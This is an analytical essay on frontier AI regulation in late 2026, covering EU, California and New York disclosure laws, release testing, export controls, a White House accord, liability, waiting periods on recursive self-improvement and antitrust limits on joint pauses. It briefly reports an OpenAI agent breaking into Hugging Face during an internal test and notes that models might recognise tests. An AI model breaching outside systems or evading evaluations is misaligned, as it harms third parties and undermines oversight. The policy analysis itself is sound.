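Critics can most easily attack a company for what it has admitted. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agent had breached Hugging Face, and senators then demanded more information from OpenAI. Anthropic's scientists discuss extinction under their own names, which gives journalists more to quote than they get from a company whose staff keep quiet. Suppose two labs each have eight dangerous incidents in a year, and one reports all eight while the other reports two. Anyone who judges them by published incidents will think the more honest lab is four times as dangerous, and its managers may decide to disclose less the next year.

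In Ding's model of safety warnings, the labs with the most to lose from publishing a warning publish fewer of them. Public anger would give labs more to lose. Resignations could make a lab less careful if its most worried employees leave and less worried people replace them.

The most criticised labs have so far continued to share information. After the September uproar, Anthropic published data on unreleased models and on how it divides its computing power, and OpenAI let in outside assessors. Openness can also attract researchers and strengthen a company's case when it asks for trust. Critics can also object when a company withholds information. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, researchers complained, and Google published one some weeks later. It may have planned to do so anyway, but the complaints gave it a reason not to wait.

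The risk that public pressure will punish the most open lab is greatest when disclosure is voluntary. If every lab had to report serious incidents, a company could no longer look safer by hiding them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, named incident reporting and testing before release among the safeguards he would add to existing liability law. Campaigners who want to avoid punishing openness could therefore demand the same reports from every lab.

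## What rules exist and whether they could slow the race

Several laws already require AI labs to report serious incidents, but reporting doesn't give anyone more time to fix what went wrong. Rules on AI can cover disclosure, testing, liability and speed. Disclosure rules make a company publish its safety plans and report accidents. Testing rules require checks on a finished model before customers can use it. Liability rules make a company pay for harm it has caused. Speed rules limit how fast a company may develop its next model, or how much it may use its own AI to develop it. By early December 2026, the United States and the European Union had measures on disclosure, testing and liability, but neither had set a limit on speed.

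| Measure | What it acts on | Who has to follow it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Disclosure and testing | Any company that offers such a model in the EU | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | Frontier developers operating in the state | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | Large developers operating in the state | Takes effect in January 2027 |
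| US testing framework | Testing before release | Companies that volunteer | Agreed in August, unpublished |
| Export-control action of June 2026 | Release | Anthropic alone | Ended on 1 July |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Internal controls and audits | Six signatories, with no penalties | Signed in September |
| Negligence and product liability law | Liability | Any company that a court can reach | In force |
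| Amodei's waiting period | Speed | Every frontier lab under the law that adopted it | Proposed |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Speed | Developers under American law | Proposed |

### Disclosure in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act covers the most competitors, because it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries "systemic risk", so its maker must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

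The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more, and can order it to withdraw a model. For models that were on sale before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

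California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest requirements for those earning over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and they may not punish staff who report catastrophic risks. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

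The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue, recently running at $68 billion a year, reaches that amount in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the company would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A lab that expects to lose customers by waiting a month could treat the Californian fine as a small expense, though it would also face bad publicity.

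SB 53's threshold may also miss some important models. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On a literal reading, the duty to report on each new frontier model would not apply to those models, even if the law covers the company because of a larger one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

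Amodei says Anthropic backed these state laws because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed safety rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He expected disclosure to produce evidence for better rules later. He now thinks that evidence has arrived and that governments should go beyond transparency. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

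### Can Washington override the states?

All the leading American labs do business in California, so its legislature can impose a common rule on them without waiting for Congress. The dispute over preemption, the use of federal law to override state law, is partly about this power.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration then asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating any new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

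Amodei opposed the 2025 attempt, and he now argues that a federal law should set minimum safety rules that states could usually make stricter. Mowshowitz agrees on frontier safety but would accept federal preemption on more ordinary questions, such as deepfakes and labelling AI content. A uniform national rule would save companies from following several sets of requirements. But if Congress overrode the states without adopting comparable duties, it would remove the only binding American safety rules the labs have.

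Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, which would need the president's signature. Trump has resisted new safety rules, so they may still come faster from the states.

### Testing before release

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The government kept a small testing programme at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed so that testers could see what the models could do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations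 by then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system giving the government early access to the most powerful models. PPC Land reported that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days for review. Trump delayed signing it after industry and David Sacks objected, and the final order allows 30 days.

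The White House and the labs agreed on the details of the safety framework in August but did not publish them. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, worried instead that officials were creating a licensing regime in secret.

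A 30-day review delays each release without necessarily making releases less frequent. If a lab finishes a model every four months, each model reaches customers a month later, but the lab still releases three a year because its researchers can start on the next model while officials review the last one.

According to Nolan, a submitted model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, and the company's own staff would have limited access to it. If that applied to every copy, the lab couldn't use the model to speed up its research for 30 days, which could make the framework more powerful. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, so a lab could use one internally for months before submitting it.

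### How export controls took two models off the market

Trump's June order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

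Export-control law lets the department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad or to foreign nationals. Officials can act quickly because Congress has already given them this authority, and companies that disobey risk severe penalties. The June episode shows that the US government can stop the sale of a frontier model within days.

The government's action against Anthropic does not show that such interventions can slow the race. Officials acted against only one company, so customers could switch to its rivals during the 19 days. Officials also had not published a test that Anthropic could have passed in advance. A lab that expects unpredictable intervention may try to please officials, or may release a model sooner, before they take an interest, and it can do either without doing more safety work.

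### The accord that six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control and audit that the accord expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

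1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

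The accord applies to work inside a lab before release, which the 30-day review mostly doesn't cover. But the company chooses its auditor, no regulator sees the results, and a signatory that violates the accord faces no penalty. The board committee may also have limited influence at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves.

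The accord also does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. A lab could satisfy all four layers while doubling its spending on capabilities research, which is why audits of this kind made AI safer in Gan's model without slowing the race. No Chinese lab signed the accord. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

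The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, and they acknowledged in the accord that lawmakers might eventually turn its measures into law, so it could serve as a draft for a binding rule. Until then, it commits careless labs to little beyond what careful labs were already doing.

### What liability adds

Liability applies to every company within a court's jurisdiction, and it doesn't require officials to predict what will go wrong. In most American negligence cases, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under Europe's new strict-liability rules for software, people injured by defective products won't have to show this.

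Amodei wants liability to remain based on fault and to operate alongside regulation. He argues that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued, because otherwise a lab would have little reason to fix a danger the law overlooked. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) likewise rejected any immunity, safe harbour or presumption in a company's favour.

The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's value, and it works poorly against a developer in China with no assets in the United States. Lawsuits are also slow, so a lab that expects a decisive lead within two years may not worry much about a judgment in five years.

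### How Anthropic's proposals changed

In June 2026, Amodei compared AI regulation to the certification of aircraft. Anthropic's framework would require outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those risks arrive sooner. According to The Decoder, the framework would also require a risk report at least every six months and set up a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose lenient ones.

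On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Amodei's November outline is stricter than both of Anthropic's earlier proposals.

| | June framework | Bill leaked in October | November outline |
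|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private evaluators it authorises | Evaluators who need no licence | Government agencies, or evaluators they license |
| What the government can block | The release of a model that poses unacceptable risks | A model, if officials show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | A release or an internal training run, through a defined administrative process |
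| State laws | Federal law overrides them only on the functions it covers | Federal law overrides some of them, in wording Anthropic promised to rewrite | States can go further in most areas |

The October bill would have been hard to use because it required officials to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. By the time they could persuade a judge, they might have little time left to act. Critics can fairly ask why Anthropic was privately offering Congress less than its chief executive had asked for in public. The November outline addresses part of this criticism, but it is an essay rather than a draft bill, and the next text Anthropic gives lawmakers will be better evidence of what it wants.

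Another proposal in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put frontier AI under a civilian-led federal system. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, wants decisions made where the public can question them, instead of inside the national security agencies. The proposed Sanders–Casar ban would affect the speed of progress most directly, because it would bar every developer under American law from building superintelligence. Demis Hassabis favours a standards body to write common tests for the whole industry. Its standards would bind a reluctant lab only if a law required them, or if customers and insurers refused to deal with companies that ignored them.

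### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November outline has five principles. The first requires labs to assess the risks of every frontier model, starting when they begin training it or using it internally. The second has the government or licensed evaluators test models, with the power to block them. The third puts evaluators inside the labs. The fourth limits the use of new models to build their successors, and the fifth regulates the pace of frontier development as a whole.

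Amodei considered capping the computing power that labs devote to capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds. A qualified agency could stop a lab from going further if its model reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei likes this option because it rewards labs for making models safer. Under such a rule, a lab that cut its safety work to save time could end up waiting longer than its rivals.

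Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, says the power to block training is close to "a license to train" and is the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Using that power depends on tests that can measure a dangerous ability before a model has it, and on the model not recognising the tests. A compute cap is cruder but easier to check. It would also directly reduce demand for chips, so it is a greater threat to Nvidia.

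OpenAI published its own essay on the same day. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI's abilities can exceed people's, and would raise those limits only as safeguards were shown to work. They disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Parekh points out that their essay proposes no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

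Under the fourth principle, the only one with a number, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human intervention or understanding.

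Suppose a lab would need 120 days to develop its next model with the AI it already has, and that a newly trained model would make the same work *s* times as fast. During a wait of *w* days, the lab continues at the old speed. The new model could have done that work in *w*/*s* days, so the rule delays the lab by

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
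|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would hardly affect a lab whose new model was only a little more useful than the last, but would considerably slow one where AI was doing most of the work. This makes it a well-targeted limit on recursive self-improvement. It also means the delay is never longer than the wait the rule imposes.

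If each new model made research ten times as fast, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 11 to 16 months over the six generations of models that Häggström assumes. That is roughly the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If each model made research only 1.3 times as fast, the waits would add 12 to 18 weeks. Häggström criticizes Anthropic for refusing to adopt the longer wait by itself, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei would answer that a lab waiting alone only gives its lead to someone else.

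Labs could also try to get around the rule. A company might improve its models in small steps, none "significantly" better than the last, or have an older model do more of the work. An inspector would need to see which model ran each experiment, so enforcing the wait depends on the evaluators in Amodei's third principle. The rule would also have to cover Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta from the same date as Anthropic and OpenAI, or the uncovered labs would gain several weeks with every generation of models.

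The AI Futures Project also wants domestic rules on the speed of AI progress. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) favor starting in the United States and extending the rules to other countries later, partly because slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Labs that want to wait may still need a law, because an agreement among them to do so could violate antitrust rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering the companies' reasons.

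Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because the labs would be promising each other to stop developing and selling products for a time. The antitrust risk depends on how they arrange the pause. If each lab decides independently to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. If they sign a common contract, a court could condemn it per se, without weighing its benefits. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

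What makes a pause effective conflicts with what makes it legal. An effective pause needs firm commitments, ways for labs to check on each other and consequences for cheating. In court, those same features would be evidence of an agreement between the labs and of its terms.

Safety may not be an acceptable defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry can't escape the Act by claiming that competition is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and fall on outsiders. But a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

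In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. The claimants will need to show that four public endorsements of an essay amounted to an agreement. The labs' best defence may be that they haven't slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new flagship models in November, so the claimants may also struggle to show that anyone received less.

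Antitrust law probably discourages milder cooperation too. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing an earlier Lawfare article, suggests that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says fear of prosecution may prevent useful cooperation such as joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources.

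### What an exemption would need to cover

The labs have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Most antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption, although many wanted clearer guidance. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and the agencies are now working on a replacement, according to the American Action Forum. Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One thought that a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing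 law, which would favour Hassabis's approach.

Guidance would help with joint testing, but probably not with a pause. A business review letter describes only the Justice Department's intentions, so it can't stop a state attorney general or a group of subscribers from suing. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge registered research ventures under the rule of reason and spares those ventures triple damages. But it excludes most agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. The labs could therefore use the Act to run a shared testing centre, but they could hardly use it to stop one another's training.

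To protect labs that agree to pause, an antitrust exemption would have to come from Congress and cover private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. Lawmakers could keep it narrow by listing the work that labs may delay, requiring an official to approve each delay, forbidding any discussion of prices or customers, and setting an expiry date. Such caution is warranted because companies have been accused of misusing this kind of agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department alleged that American carmakers had used an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls as a way to delay installing them.

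Felstead prefers a statute that would require every lab to stop at a certain threshold, which would make the exemption unnecessary. The labs would be obeying the law, so they would not need an agreement with each other. They also could not decide for themselves when to compete, which is the power that critics of regulatory capture most fear an exemption would give them.

### Declarations from abroad

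International statements have so far created few binding obligations. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It contains promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

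The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework within a year. China and the United States, the two governments that matter most, belong to both the G20 and the UN, so either process could include them. Neither proposal yet contains a limit that inspectors could verify.

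### Which rules would change the incentive to race

Rules that require labs to report incidents or hire auditors don't change what a lab would lose if a rival built general AI first. A release review helps somewhat if it applies to every lab, because none can then reach the market sooner by skipping the tests. Only a limit on development itself would let a lab slow its research without falling behind, and only relative to rivals under the same limit.

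Rules on release also don't cover dangers that arise before a model has customers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test and relied partly on an unreleased model, so even a perfect inspection at launch would have come too late. A release rule could even speed up research for a while, because a lab waiting for approval can run experiments on the chips it had set aside to serve the new model.

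The objection is weaker when a review is long or uncertain. A lab funds its research partly by selling models, and investors would be less willing to fund a product that might never reach the market. But this pressure works slowly, and a lab with tens of billions of dollars from investors could continue its research for a year or more without a new release.

Some existing rules cover labs' internal work. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the White House Accord covers training. But California can't order a lab to stop based on those summaries, and the accord gives nobody that power. If officials learned that a lab's AI was building its own successor, they would still have to persuade a legislature to act or repurpose export controls.
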